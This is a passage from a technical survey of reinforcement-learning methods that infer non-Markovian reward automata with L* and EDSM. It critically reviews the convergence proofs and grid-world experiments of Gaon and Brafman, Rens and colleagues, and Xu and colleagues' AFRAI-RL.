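To find the right automaton, the agent has to try different sequences of actions, not just different actions. Q-learning tends to repeat a path once it has earned a reward, which gives the automaton learner little new data. R-max tries every action in every state, but not in every order. Gaon and Brafman therefore make both algorithms sometimes choose random actions. They also make R-max observe a reward several times before recording it, in case it is non-Markovian.

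### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that a finite automaton can recognise the rewarded histories. It also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs and chooses every action in every state with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. Under these conditions, the combination of this algorithm with L\* converges to an optimal policy with probability 1.

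L\* asks a bounded number of queries, so the proof only has to show that the agent answers each one in finite time. The proof assumes that each step of a queried sequence has the required outcome with probability greater than some $c > 0$. An attempt at a sequence of length $\ell$ then succeeds with probability at least $c^\ell$, so the agent eventually produces the sequence. The same argument holds for counterexamples, because the minimum exploration rate ensures that the agent keeps trying the necessary actions. Once the automaton is correct, the reward is Markovian in the product MDP and the usual convergence result applies.

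Under this argument, a hard sequence only delays the agent, and the theorem sets no time limit. If each step succeeds with probability 0.6, a sequence of 20 steps takes about 27,000 attempts on average. For an impossible sequence, however, no positive $c$ exists, and the agent in the pseudocode would keep trying forever. The proof does not deal with this case, even though it is very common when the letters are raw states. The cap of $k$ attempts prevents the endless loop, but the theorem doesn't cover the capped version.

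The counterexample part of the proof has a similar gap, but it is harmless because a mistake about unattainable sequences never reduces the agent's reward.

### The bandit experiment

A multi-armed bandit is a problem with a single state, in which the agent chooses one of several arms at each step. Gaon and Brafman made the reward depend on earlier choices and tested four rules:

- Rule 1 rewards arm 3 after four consecutive uses of arm 1.
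- Rule 2 is the same, but the reward arrives three steps later.
- Rule 3 rewards arm 2 after two consecutive uses of arm 3.
- Rule 4 gives the rewards of both rule 1 and rule 3.

Each run lasted 4 million steps, divided into 200,000 episodes of 20 steps. Every 100,000 steps, the experimenters measured the average reward of the current best policy over 20 trials. When they supplied the correct automaton, both Q-learning and R-max found the optimal policy before the first test. Without an automaton, the greedy policy always picks the same arm and earns nothing.

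L\* did much better than EDSM here. The letters are the arms and the environment is deterministic, so the agent can answer any membership query at the first attempt. Counterexamples are also quick to find. If the agent chooses among the three arms at random, any five consecutive steps earn the reward of rule 1 with probability 1/243, and an episode contains 16 five-step stretches.

EDSM (evidence-driven state merging) builds a tree of all the logged traces and merges states that do not conflict, starting with those for which it has the most evidence. In the office example, merging the start state with the state after c turns c into a loop, so any number of coffees before the mail counts the same. This merge is correct and helps the automaton generalise, but a wrong merge early on can make later merges wrong too. On the bandit, EDSM often produced automata that were too large or misrepresented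 the reward, which lowered its average reward.

### The robot world

The 5×5 grid is much harder because actions are unreliable. A move goes in the intended direction 60% of the time and to either side 20% of the time each. Cleaning, picking and putting fail 40% of the time. Every move and every illegal action costs 1 point, and a trial ends after 60 steps or when the robot has finished all its chores. The non-Markovian rewards followed four schemes:

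- Scheme 1 rewards every fruit the robot picks after cleaning all the stains.
- Scheme 2 is the same, but only the first fruit counts and the reward arrives three steps later.
- Scheme 3 rewards picking a fruit if the previous two actions were moves to the right.
- Scheme 4 gives the rewards of both scheme 1 and scheme 3.

Plain R-max, which has no memory, made no real progress on scheme 1, and Gaon and Brafman do not explain why. This is puzzling because the stain locations are part of the state, and a successful clean changes the state. If the state therefore shows which stains remain, the robot needs almost no memory to predict this reward.

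Each run lasted 25 million steps, and the results are averages over 11 runs. The table gives the outcomes, with approximate step counts in millions (M). "Rewards" means non-Markovian rewards.

| Scheme | Combined with | Correct automaton supplied | L\* | EDSM | No automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R-max | optimal, 2M | no real progress | optimal, but not yet at 8M | no real progress |
| 2 | R-max | optimal, 1M | did not converge | improved towards optimal | did not converge |
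| 2 | Q-learning | optimal, 3M | improved, but still poor | optimal, 3M | suboptimal after 25M |
| 3 | both | optimal, 6M | optimal, 10M | stuck at one reward | no rewards |
| 4 | R-max | best policy, 5M | two rewards, 8M | two rewards, 8M | no rewards |
| 4 | Q-learning | half the rewards, 15M | half the rewards, 15M | one reward | one reward |

Results on Scheme 1 were worse with Q-learning than with R-max. EDSM did slightly better there than the correct automaton because its automata partly encoded the objects' locations on that map.

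Gaon and Brafman conclude that L\* suits short, simple reward rules like those of the bandit and that EDSM is better in the more realistic robot world. The table only partly supports this. EDSM won on schemes 1 and 2, but L\* won on scheme 3 and matched or beat EDSM on scheme 4. EDSM also benefited from changes made to get the algorithms to converge. Gaon and Brafman shortened the traces towards the length of the shortest rewarded one and kept only 1,000 negative traces. If an inferred automaton had more than 20 states, they halved the maximum length of the negative traces and tried again, up to 20 times.

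### Why L\* failed on some schemes

Gaon and Brafman attribute the failure on scheme 1 to sparse traces. The agent rarely produced the sequences that L\* asked about, which made it a poor teacher. L\* slowly learned a large automaton that overfitted to the map.

The difference between schemes 1 and 3 fits this explanation. In scheme 3, three actions can be enough for a reward if a fruit is in the right place, while in scheme 1 the robot first has to reach and clean two stains. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, a three-step query succeeds on about 22% of attempts and a ten-step query on about 0.6%.

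Rewarded traces can't have been scarce, because EDSM learned scheme 1 from whatever traces exploration produced. But L\* lacked answers for the particular sequences it queried. The huge alphabet probably made this worse. A budget of 25 million steps allows about 417,000 full-length trials, or 66 attempts at each of the 6,300 letters after one history. Since L\* succeeded on scheme 3, the implementation presumably made fewer attempts or used fewer letters, but the paper doesn't give either number. Tagging impossible sequences as negative would also explain why the automaton grew large and fitted the map, as in the corridor example.

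Hyde and Santos later wrote that the approach "was shown to be sample inefficient", though they did not test it. This is, if anything, too mild for schemes 1 and 2, where 25 million steps were not enough for L\* to find a good policy. It is less fair for scheme 3, where L\* needed about 10 million steps but an agent that already had the correct automaton needed 6 million, so many of the steps went into learning to act in a noisy grid. EDSM was also slow, needing more than 8 million steps on scheme 1 compared with 2 million for the correct automaton. Gaon and Brafman list the large sample sizes as a problem and suggest exploring whole sequences, for example by occasionally performing a series of random trials.

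Christoffersen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior*, criticise the automaton learners more than the exploration. They argue that L\* and EDSM are both sensitive to noise and often produce large automata even for simple rewards. They also object that Gaon and Brafman's paper lacks a comparison with state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, AutRL, uses a passive learner that tolerates noise and penalises large automata. They tested it on similar small tasks, including a bandit that rewards one exact sequence of six actions and a 5×5 grid with and without noise. AutRL needed fewer environment steps than a standard deep reinforcement learning method with a recurrent network. But they did not run L\* or EDSM on these tasks, so their results don't show how much AutRL improves on either.

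One of their results suggests that an agent may not always need the exact automaton that L\* aims for. In a hallway task, the agent had to reach the right end and then return to the left end. In one run, the learned automaton misclassified some histories because it accepted the fourth square from the left instead of the left end. It still recorded whether the agent had been to the right end, which was all the agent needed to learn an optimal policy.

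## Rens and colleagues: planning the answer to each query in a known environment

Gaon and Brafman's agent does not know how its actions will turn out, so it answers a query by trying until it happens to produce the right sequence. Rens and colleagues study an easier problem, in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and the labelling function and lacks only the reward machine. For example, a robot might have a map of a building and know how reliably it moves, but not know what its users will reward. With a model of the environment, the agent can plan how to produce each sequence that L\* queries.

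Rens and Raskin proposed the approach in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (January 2020) and tested it with an approximate planner. The 2021 version computes exact plans and proves two theorems about the reward the agent will earn.

### The treasure map and the learning loop

In the running example, an agent on a grid can obtain a treasure map (m), buy equipment (e), hire a guide (g), collect treasure (t) and sell it to a jeweller (j). The unknown machine has five states and gives these rewards:

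| State | m | e | g | t | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has map | 0 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| has equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| has guide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| has treasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

Each event with a positive reward moves the machine to its next state. A sale takes it back to "has map", so the agent can go on another hunt. All other events leave the state unchanged. On most steps the agent only walks and gets the empty label, which always earns the same small penalty. The agent can recognise these steps, so L\* works with only five letters.

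The agent then alternates between learning and earning:

1. It answers membership queries until the observation table is closed and consistent, and builds a hypothesis.
2. It forms the product MDP of the environment and the hypothesis, and computes the policy with the highest average reward per step.
3. If that average is lower than a value that a human expert considers achievable, the agent acts at random until a reward contradicts the hypothesis.
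4. Otherwise it follows the policy until a reward contradicts the hypothesis.
5. It gives the counterexample to L\* and returns to the first step.

Rens and colleagues plan with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Such a program takes a formal model and computes, for example, the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given set of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on a children's board game with about 22,500 states, where Storm finds the best chance of winning and a policy that achieves it.

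The framework also needs a *reset action*, which the agent can take in any state. It returns the environment and the machine to their start states, at a fixed cost. Rens and colleagues acknowledge that not every system allows this.

### Answering a query by planning

*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks that in reinforcement learning there is "no obvious way to perform membership queries". When the environment is known, the learner can perform a query by solving an ordinary planning problem to produce the label sequence.

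Suppose L\* asks about the labels $z_1 z_2 \dots z_k$. The agent builds a new MDP whose states are pairs $(s,i)$, where $s$ is the environment state and $i$ counts how many of the labels it has already produced. After each step:

- if the label is empty, $i$ stays the same;
- if the label is $z_{i+1}$, the count rises to $i+1$;
- if it is any other label, the attempt has failed and the agent resets.

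The goal is to reach any pair $(s,k)$. On a grid of 100 cells, a query of four labels gives 500 pairs. The agent may take any route between events, whereas Gaon and Brafman's agent must reproduce every environment state in the query.

Rens and colleagues offer two definitions of the best plan. MAX looks for the policy with the highest probability of success in one attempt. Write $v$ for a pair $(s,i)$ and $x_v$ for the best probability of reaching the goal from it. Then $x_v = 1$ at the goal, $x_v = 0$ wherever the goal is out of reach, and elsewhere

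$$x_v = \max_a \sum_{v'} p(v'|v,a)\,x_{v'}.$$

Here a failed attempt has to count as a dead end. If the run continued from the start instead, the agent would almost surely succeed eventually with any attainable sequence, and there would be nothing to maximise.

MIN looks for the policy that needs the fewest steps on average, including the steps of failed attempts and the resets. If $y_v$ is the expected number of steps still to go, then $y_v = 0$ at the goal and elsewhere

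$$y_v = 1 + \min_a \sum_{v'} p(v'|v,a)\,y_{v'}.$$

This time, a reset leads back to the start and the run continues. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives linear programs that solve both kinds of problem in polynomial time.

With MAX, let $\alpha$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability $1-\alpha$, and the reset makes the attempts independent, so all of the first $n$ fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The agent has therefore answered the query within $n$ attempts with probability

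$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

If $\alpha = 0.3$, ten attempts are enough 97% of the time, and the average is $1/\alpha$, or a little over three.

The two plans can differ greatly. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a risky one takes 10 steps and succeeds half the time. MAX chooses the safe route, which takes about 111 steps on average. MIN chooses the risky one, which takes two attempts and one reset on average, or 21 steps.

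MAX would be almost useless in the treasure-map world. Events happen there only when the agent buys, collects or sells something, and an unreliable move just delays the agent. Given enough time, the agent can produce any sequence with probability 1 by a short or long route, so MAX does not favor the short one. Rens and colleagues use MIN in all their experiments.

Planning also reveals when a query has no answer. If $\alpha = 0$, the sequence is unattainable, and the agent can find this out without taking a step, which Gaon and Brafman's agent could not do. The agent will never need the reward for such a sequence when it plans, so Rens and Raskin suggest giving L\* an arbitrary one. But as in the corridor example, an invented answer can force L\* to add states that the task doesn't need. The 2021 paper does not discuss unattainable sequences.

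The planner in the first version was cruder. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which compares actions by simulating what might follow them, and it pursued the labels one at a time, so it could choose a quick way to the first label that left the agent badly placed to reach the second. The agent still learned the correct machine in every trial, whether its actions worked 75%, 85% or 95% of the time.

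### The expert value

The expert supplies an average reward per step that the agent should be able to achieve. If a hypothesis were correct on every attainable sequence, its best policy would earn the true optimum, which is at least the expert's figure. A hypothesis with a lower predicted value must therefore be wrong. This gives the agent only part of an equivalence oracle, because it can use the figure to reject a hypothesis but not to find a counterexample. To find one, the agent chooses uniformly among all its actions, including the reset.

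The test can detect a hypothesis that predicts too little reward, but not one that predicts too much. The agent can discover an overprediction only by following the policy and receiving less reward than it expected.

Rens and colleagues warn against the expert setting the number too high. If it is above the true optimum, even the correct machine fails the test, and the agent keeps looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. In their experiments they knew the true machine and could set the number at a little over 90% of the optimum, but a real expert has to estimate the optimum. The first version used a similar threshold and proposed setting it to the highest return from a trial phase, but a lucky trial could put it above what any policy can earn on average.

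### What the two theorems guarantee

By Theorem 5.1, an agent that follows the best policy for its hypothesis will, with probability 1, either earn the predicted average reward in the long run or find a counterexample.

The proof considers the true machine and the hypothesis running side by side in the same environment, with a special state that the process enters as soon as their rewards differ. Under a fixed policy this is a finite Markov chain, so it eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves. If that group is the special state, the agent has found a counterexample. In any other group, the two machines give the same reward at every step, and the agent earns what the hypothesis predicts. Because the reset action lets the agent return to the start from anywhere, the best achievable average reward is the same from every state, so the prediction holds wherever the chain settles.

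By Theorem 5.2, if the expert's value does not exceed the true optimum, the agent will, with probability 1, learn a hypothesis whose predicted value is at least the expert's. While the prediction is below the expert's value, the agent acts at random, and by a lemma, random play finds a counterexample with probability 1 whenever the hypothesis is not equivalent to the true machine. L\* can propose only a limited number of wrong hypotheses, so the prediction must eventually reach the expert's value. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 together imply that the agent eventually earns at least that value.

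The lemma is slightly too strong as stated, because random play cannot distinguish machines that differ only on unattainable sequences, like the two in the corridor example. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by assuming that only one machine encodes the reward. Theorem 5.2 still holds without that assumption, because a machine that is correct on all attainable sequences predicts the true optimum and passes the expert's test.

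Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will learn the correct machine. For example, the office machine could give a reward of 5 instead of 1 at the office if the agent picks up the mail three times in a row before the coffee. The observation table in the office example never includes the sequence mmmco, so L\* would still propose the ordinary three-state machine. If the expert's number is no higher than what the agent can earn in ordinary rounds, the hypothesis passes. The agent then picks up the mail once per round, receives the rewards it predicted, and may never learn about the larger reward.

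More data from the same policy would not help. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove in general that if two models agree on every history a policy can generate, no amount of data collected under that policy can favour one over the other. They also give an algorithm that identifies the experiment needed to tell the models apart, but it requires both models, and the agent here has only one. If the expert knew the exact optimum, the agent might still have a wrong machine, but it would earn as much reward as with the right one.

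The theorems set no time limit either, and random play can be very slow. The treasure hunter has seven ordinary actions and a reset, so random play resets on one step in eight on average. The chance of going 35 steps without a reset is less than 1%, and those steps must also include the right events in the right order.

### The treasure-map and cube experiments

Rens and colleagues tested the method on the treasure map and on a second task, the cube problem, which takes place on an open 5×5 grid. Two cells produce the label a, two produce b, and certain sequences of these labels earn 1 or 2 points. In both tasks, an action fails 5% of the time and leaves the agent where it was. The counts are averages over ten trials for the treasure map and five for the cube problem.

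| | Treasure map | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| States in the smallest correct machine | 5 | 6 |
| Optimal average reward per step | 9.884 | 0.1624 |
| Expert value | 9 | 0.15 |
| Membership queries | 835 | 850 |
| Counterexamples | 509 | 248 |
| Steps per episode, L\* agent | 507 | 75 |
| Steps per episode, DQN | 1,014 | 600 |
| Seconds per episode, L\* agent | 24.9 | 1.1 |
| Seconds per episode, DQN | 10.4 | 45 |

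An average reward of 9.884 per step is plausible for the treasure map. One hunt earns 340 points with equipment or 345 with a guide, so the agent would reach that average by completing a hunt about every 35 steps.

Rens and colleagues report that L\* learned the correct machine in both tasks. For the cube, they had written the true machine with seven states, and L\* found an equivalent one with six. A smaller machine shrinks the product MDP in proportion to the number of machine states, not exponentially as they say. On the 5×5 grid, the product MDP shrinks from 175 states to 150.

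Rens and colleagues compared their L\* agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. Since an ordinary DQN has no memory, they gave it the current label and a count of how often each label had occurred since the last reset. The L\* agent earned significantly more reward, and its results varied much less.

The counts are a poor memory for these tasks because they discard the order of events. Buying equipment before getting the map produces the same counts as buying it afterwards, but only a purchase made after getting the map earns 80 points and makes the treasure valuable. A recurrent network, which reads the labels in order, would have been a stronger baseline. The L\* agent was also given all the transition probabilities, while the DQN had to learn from experience how to navigate the grid.

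The episodes differed in length too, because Rens and colleagues wanted the total running times to be similar. If anything, this favours the DQN, which had two to eight times as many steps per episode to collect reward. The L\* agent's totals also include the rewards and penalties it received while answering queries and looking for counterexamples. In the first version, the actions it took to answer queries did not count against it.

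### Too many counterexamples

The experiments' reported counterexample counts, 509 for the five-state machine and 248 for the six-state one, exceed the theoretical limit of $n-1$, which is four for the first machine and five for the second.

For the treasure map, L\* should not need any counterexamples. If it begins with one column for each label, as in the office example, those columns are enough to tell all five states apart, because the five rows of rewards in the machine's table are all different. The row of m doesn't match the row of the empty sequence, so it moves to the upper part. The rows of me and mg follow, and then the row of met. The table is now closed and consistent, with 26 rows and 130 cells, and the first hypothesis is correct. Its predicted value is 9.884, so it also passes the expert's test. In this form, the experiment would never need the expert value.

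The figures for the treasure map are also inconsistent. When L\* adds a counterexample in the usual way, the upper part of the table gains at least one new row. That row has five extensions, each with at least five cells to fill, which gives L\* about 25 new sequences to ask about. With 509 counterexamples, it would have made more than 12,000 queries, but the paper reports 835. Most of the 509 events counted as counterexamples therefore cannot have extended the table in this way.

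The account of the cube experiment has a similar problem. Rens and colleagues write that the first hypothesis falls short of 0.15, that random exploration soon finds a counterexample, and that L\* then learns a correct machine. That is only one counterexample, found during exploration, but they also report an average of 248 found during exploitation. The 850 queries are less surprising, because one long random trace can add many rows to L\*'s observation table.

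Neither version of the paper explains these figures. They may count every reward that contradicted a prediction, including repeats of the same error, or the implementation may have raised false alarms. The first version reports far fewer counterexamples on a slightly different treasure map with two jewellers. There were between 8 and 11 per trial when the agent planned its actions during exploitation, and between 0.4 and 0.9 when it acted at random. An average of 0.4 over ten trials means that at least six trials had no counterexample. Since the agent learned the correct machine every time, its first hypothesis must have been right in those trials.

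## AFRAI-RL: training the agent to answer its own queries

Rens and colleagues' agent can plan how to produce a queried sequence because it knows how its actions will turn out. An agent without that knowledge can still learn to produce the sequence by trial and error, just as it learns to earn rewards. Xu and colleagues built their algorithm AFRAI-RL (Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning) on this idea. They first released the paper in 2020 and published it at the CD-MAKE conference in 2021.

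*Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) describes AFRAI-RL as turning the membership query into a separate reinforcement learning problem. The agent knows the labelling function but not the transition probabilities, and it keeps two Q-tables. It uses one to learn to produce the sequences that L\* queries, and the other to learn to earn reward under the current hypothesis.

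### Yes/no queries about labels and rewards

For L\*, Xu and colleagues translate the reward machine into an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences of label-reward pairs. If the machine has transition function $\delta$ and reward function $\rho$, the automaton has the transitions

$$\delta'\bigl(u,(\ell,r)\bigr) = \begin{cases} \delta(u,\ell) & \text{if } r = \rho(u,\ell),\\ \bot & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

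The new state $\bot$ is the sink for wrong pairs and the only rejecting state. For the office machine, the automaton accepts (m,0), (c,0), (o,1) and rejects the other seven ways of attaching rewards of 0 and 1 to the sequence mco.

The translation adds only one state (Lemma 1 of the paper), but it multiplies the size of the alphabet by the number of possible rewards. The treasure map has five labels and six rewards, so the automaton's alphabet would have 30 letters. A sequence of three labels could come with $6^3 = 216$ reward sequences, and the automaton accepts only one of them. The learner also has to know the possible rewards in advance. If a reward can take any value in a range, Xu and colleagues prove that a finite machine can still approximate it to any precision by rounding. But for rewards between 0 and 1, rounding to two decimal places makes the alphabet 101 times as large as the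 set of labels.

A single run can answer many queries, so more queries do not necessarily require more runs. On the office machine, the original L\* makes 13 yes/no queries before it proposes its first hypothesis, "always 0". These cover the empty sequence, the six pairs, and the six ways of continuing after (m,1). Three runs that produce m, c and o answer all 13, because finding that m earns 0 also rules out every sequence beginning with (m,1).

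This saving depends on remembering every trace. In AFRAI-RL, the agent stores a trace it produced for a membership query only if the trace does not contradict that query, so it may have to produce the same labels again to answer a query with different guessed rewards.

To turn the learned automaton back into a reward machine, the learner has to find, for each state and label, the reward that avoids the sink. The paper's formal definition of the hypothesis omits this step. In that definition, the letters are plain labels and the output is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, which can work only if 1 and 0 are the only rewards.

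### The query automaton

Suppose L\* asks about (m,0), (c,0), (o,1), and the agent has never produced the label sequence mco. AFRAI-RL then builds a *query automaton*, a reward machine whose states form a chain. This automaton gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label of the sequence. Each cell shows the next state and the reward.

| State | m | c | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_0$ | $w_1$, 1 | $w_0$, 0 | $w_0$, 0 |
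| $w_1$ | $w_1$, 0 | $w_2$, 1 | $w_1$, 0 |
| $w_2$ | $w_2$, 0 | $w_2$, 0 | $w_3$, 1 |
| $w_3$ | $w_3$, 0 | $w_3$, 0 | $w_3$, 0 |

The query automaton's rewards exist only for training. The environment's own rewards go into the trace, but the agent ignores them when it decides how to act. It learns from the automaton's rewards, using the same update rule as with a known reward machine, and stores the results in a separate Q-function, $q_m$.

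The agent receives its first reward as soon as it reaches the mail, so it can learn that part of the route before it completes the sequence. If only the complete sequence earned a reward, the agent would have to produce mco by chance before it could learn anything. After every step, the agent also updates the entries for the other states of the chain, as in CRM.

The query automaton does not depend on the guessed rewards, so all eight queries about mco use the same automaton. The pseudocode also keeps the Q-table from one query to the next, so what the agent learned for mco helps with a later query about mcc. But if the next query starts with c, the entries for $w_0$ still send the agent to the mail first, and the agent has to unlearn them.

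A more serious problem is that the chain doesn't penalize wrong labels. Suppose the shortest way from the mail to the coffee leads through the office, and a longer way avoids it. An agent on the short route produces m, o, c, o and collects all three rewards sooner than it would on the long route, so Q-learning prefers the short route because of discounting. But m, o, c, o doesn't answer a query about mco, and the agent produces the right sequence less often as it learns this policy. Rens and colleagues avoid this by treating any wrong label as a failed attempt. The query automaton could do the same if wrong labels led to a dead end and only the empty label left its state unchanged.

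Xu and colleagues do not discuss the empty label. They count the answer to a query as yes if the recorded trace begins with the queried sequence. Since the mail and the coffee are usually several steps apart, this test makes sense only if the agent leaves uneventful steps out of the trace or the queries include them.

### When the answer is no

The agent answers the query about (m,0), (c,0), (o,1) as follows:

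1. It searches its stored traces. If one of them begins with these three pairs, the answer is yes. If one begins with the same labels but a different reward, the answer is no.
2. Otherwise it runs episodes with the query automaton. It usually takes the action with the highest value in $q_m$ and sometimes a random one.
3. If an episode begins with the three pairs, the answer is yes.
4. If an episode contradicts one of the guessed rewards, the answer is no.
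5. If neither has happened after $C$ episodes, the answer is no for the time being. Xu and colleagues set $C = 500$.

The agent can answer no as soon as a reward contradicts the query. If the query had been (m,0), (c,1), (o,1), the agent could answer before reaching the office, once it had picked up the mail and then the coffee without a reward. Because one contradicting reward is enough for the agent to answer no, the method relies on deterministic rewards and correct labels. Xu and colleagues leave incorrect labels to future work.

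The pseudocode has a slip in its last step. The loop stops after $C$ episodes, but the test for answering no requires more than $C$, so a query that used up its episodes would be answered yes. The accompanying text gives the answer in this case as 0, which means no.

Gaon and Brafman's agent also gives up after a fixed number of attempts, but AFRAI-RL can later correct the resulting answers. Its agent keeps a list of the sequences it has rejected and compares every later trace with it, whether the trace comes from a membership query or from ordinary learning. If a trace starts with a rejected sequence, the agent changes that sequence's cell in the observation table to yes and checks again whether the table is closed and consistent.

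L\* was not designed for answers that change. A wrong "no" may lead the learner to add rows and columns that it doesn't need, and the learner does not remove them after the correction. The limit of $n-1$ failed equivalence queries also no longer applies, since a hypothesis may fail merely because a "no" was wrong. But each cell can change from "no" to "yes" only once, so the corrections to a given table must eventually end.

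The agent's wrong answers about an unattainable label sequence are never corrected. The reward machine assigns some reward to every label sequence, so the correct answer to one of the queries about each sequence is yes. But the agent answers no to all of them because it can never produce the labels. L\* then learns the set of traces that can occur in the environment, and representing that set may take more states than the reward machine has.

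In the corridor with the office at one end and the coffee at the other, o and c never come directly after each other. Suppose there are empty cells between the rooms, so that the agent can leave a room and come straight back. The smallest automaton that fits the agent's answers must then track where the agent is, and it has five states, including the sink. The two-state machine that gives a reward for o after c is correct on every attainable sequence, but its translation has only three states.

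Xu and colleagues overlook this in their convergence proof. They state that the agent will eventually answer every query correctly, so L\* will find the smallest automaton for the true machine. The extra states require more queries but don't lower the reward the agent can earn.

### The second Q-function

Once the table is closed and consistent, the agent builds a hypothesis and switches to its second Q-function, $q_h$. It then tries to earn real rewards, using ordinary Q-learning on the product of the environment and the hypothesis. It learns from the reward it received for the current state of the hypothesis, and from the rewards the hypothesis predicts for all the other states.

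Suppose the hypothesis is the two-state machine that rewards o after c, and the environment allows every sequence. Whenever the agent enters the office without coffee, it also updates the entry for entering with coffee, as if it had earned 1. It soon learns to fetch the coffee and go to the office. When it gets there without having picked up the mail, it receives 0, so the trace is a counterexample.

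Rewards that the hypothesis fails to predict are harder to find. The initial hypothesis predicts 0 for everything, so the agent must come across m, c, o by accident. The query automaton cannot help, because L\* has not yet queried that sequence. Xu and colleagues therefore begin with random exploration to produce the first counterexamples.

Each wrong prediction gives two counterexamples to the hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis rejects the trace (c,0), (o,0), which occurred, and accepts (c,0), (o,1), which the environment does not produce. Xu and colleagues call the first a negative counterexample and the second a positive one. An agent can observe only the first kind, but it can infer the second when rewards are deterministic.

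AFRAI-RL adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the observation table. The counterexample is the trace of a whole episode, and episodes lasted between 200 and 800 steps in the experiments, so it can add hundreds of rows. Xu and colleagues quote a bound on the number of membership queries that grows only logarithmically with the counterexample's length. That bound applies to the version of L\* that uses Rivest and Schapire's binary search, which AFRAI-RL does not use.

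The equivalence query ends only when the agent finds a counterexample. If the hypothesis is correct on all attainable sequences, the agent keeps learning to act with it.

### The convergence theorem and its episode length

Let $|\mathcal{M}|$ be the number of environment states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of states of the true reward machine. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 3 says that AFRAI-RL converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if each episode has at least

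$$2^{|\mathcal{M}|+1}\,(|\mathcal{A}|+1) - 1$$

steps. They take this number from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the passive method JIRP. Its appendix asks how long an episode must be for a mistake in the hypothesis to show up:

- Labels alone don't always reveal where the agent is. An automaton that recognises the attainable label sequences may have to keep track of the set of places where the agent could be, and there are up to $2^{|\mathcal{M}|}$ such sets.
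- Combining this automaton with the translation of a reward machine gives up to $2^{|\mathcal{M}|}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$ states.
- If two automata with $p$ and $q$ states accept different strings, they disagree on some string of length at most $p+q-1$.
- The hypothesis is never larger than the true machine, so the two combined automata have at most $2^{|\mathcal{M}|+1}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$ states between them.

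An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually try every sequence that fits in an episode, including one where the two machines disagree.

The episodes in the experiments were far shorter than this condition requires. The office grid has 9×12 = 108 cells, and $2^{109}$ is about $6.5 \times 10^{32}$. With a four-state reward machine, the required length is about $3.2 \times 10^{33}$ steps, but the episodes had 200 or 800. For the 21×21 Minecraft grid, the required length exceeds $10^{133}$ steps, and the episodes had 400.

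The condition is much stronger than necessary. Instead of tracking sets of places, one can follow the actual environment state together with the states of the two machines. If the hypothesis has $|\mathcal{H}|$ states, there are $|\mathcal{M}|\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{H}|$ combinations. The shortest path to a disagreement never visits the same combination twice, because the agent could otherwise leave out the loop in between. Some disagreement must therefore appear within

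$$|\mathcal{M}|\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{H}|$$

steps. For the office grid and two machines with four states each, this is 1,728 steps. That is still more than Xu and colleagues used, but it is a worst case, and a disagreement may well appear sooner.

Xu and colleagues have even less need for a minimum episode length, because they count only sequences that fit into one episode as attainable. The agent therefore always has some chance of discovering a mistake on an attainable sequence, however short the episodes are. The JIRP paper doesn't limit attainable sequences in this way, so episode length matters there. An agent trained on 200-step episodes may learn a machine that is correct for the first 200 steps but wrong after that.

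None of these arguments limits how many episodes the agent needs.

### Five tasks in two grid worlds

Xu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL on three tasks in the office grid and two in a grid based on the game Minecraft. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and it slips to each of the two adjacent cells with probability 0.05. The office tasks require it to visit the places a, b and c in a given order. In the Minecraft tasks, it collects materials in order and takes them to a workbench.

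They compared AFRAI-RL with three other methods:

- JIRP-SAT infers the smallest reward machine that fits the counterexamples collected so far, using a solver for logical formulas.
- LRM-QRM also infers a reward machine passively and combines it with Q-learning.
- PPO2 is a deep reinforcement learning method that does not learn a machine. Xu and colleagues gave it a history of past states as a memory.

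They ran each method ten times on each task. The table gives the average number of steps until AFRAI-RL reached an optimal policy.

| Task | Required order | Steps per episode | Training steps | AFRAI-RL converged after | Other methods that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | a, b, a, c | 200 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | none |
| Office 2 | b, c, a, repeated | 800 | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | none |
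| Office 3 | c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | JIRP-SAT, 4,500,000 |
| Hammer | string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400 | 400,000 | 190,000 | none |
| Spear | string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 400 | 250,000 | 170,000 | none |

The paper reports "170,000 million training steps" for the spear. The whole training run had only 250,000 steps, so "million" must be a mistake.

Xu and colleagues say that, at worst, AFRAI-RL converges "88.8% faster" than any of the other methods. Office 3 is the only task on which another method converged. AFRAI-RL took 4.0 million steps there and JIRP-SAT took 4.5 million, so AFRAI-RL needed about 89% as many steps, or about 11% fewer.

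On the other four tasks, the comparison shows only that the other methods did not converge before training ended. The difference is large on Office 1, where AFRAI-RL needed a fifth of the available steps. On Office 2 it needed 90% of them, so the difference may be small, since a method that would have converged after 2.1 million steps would still count as a failure.

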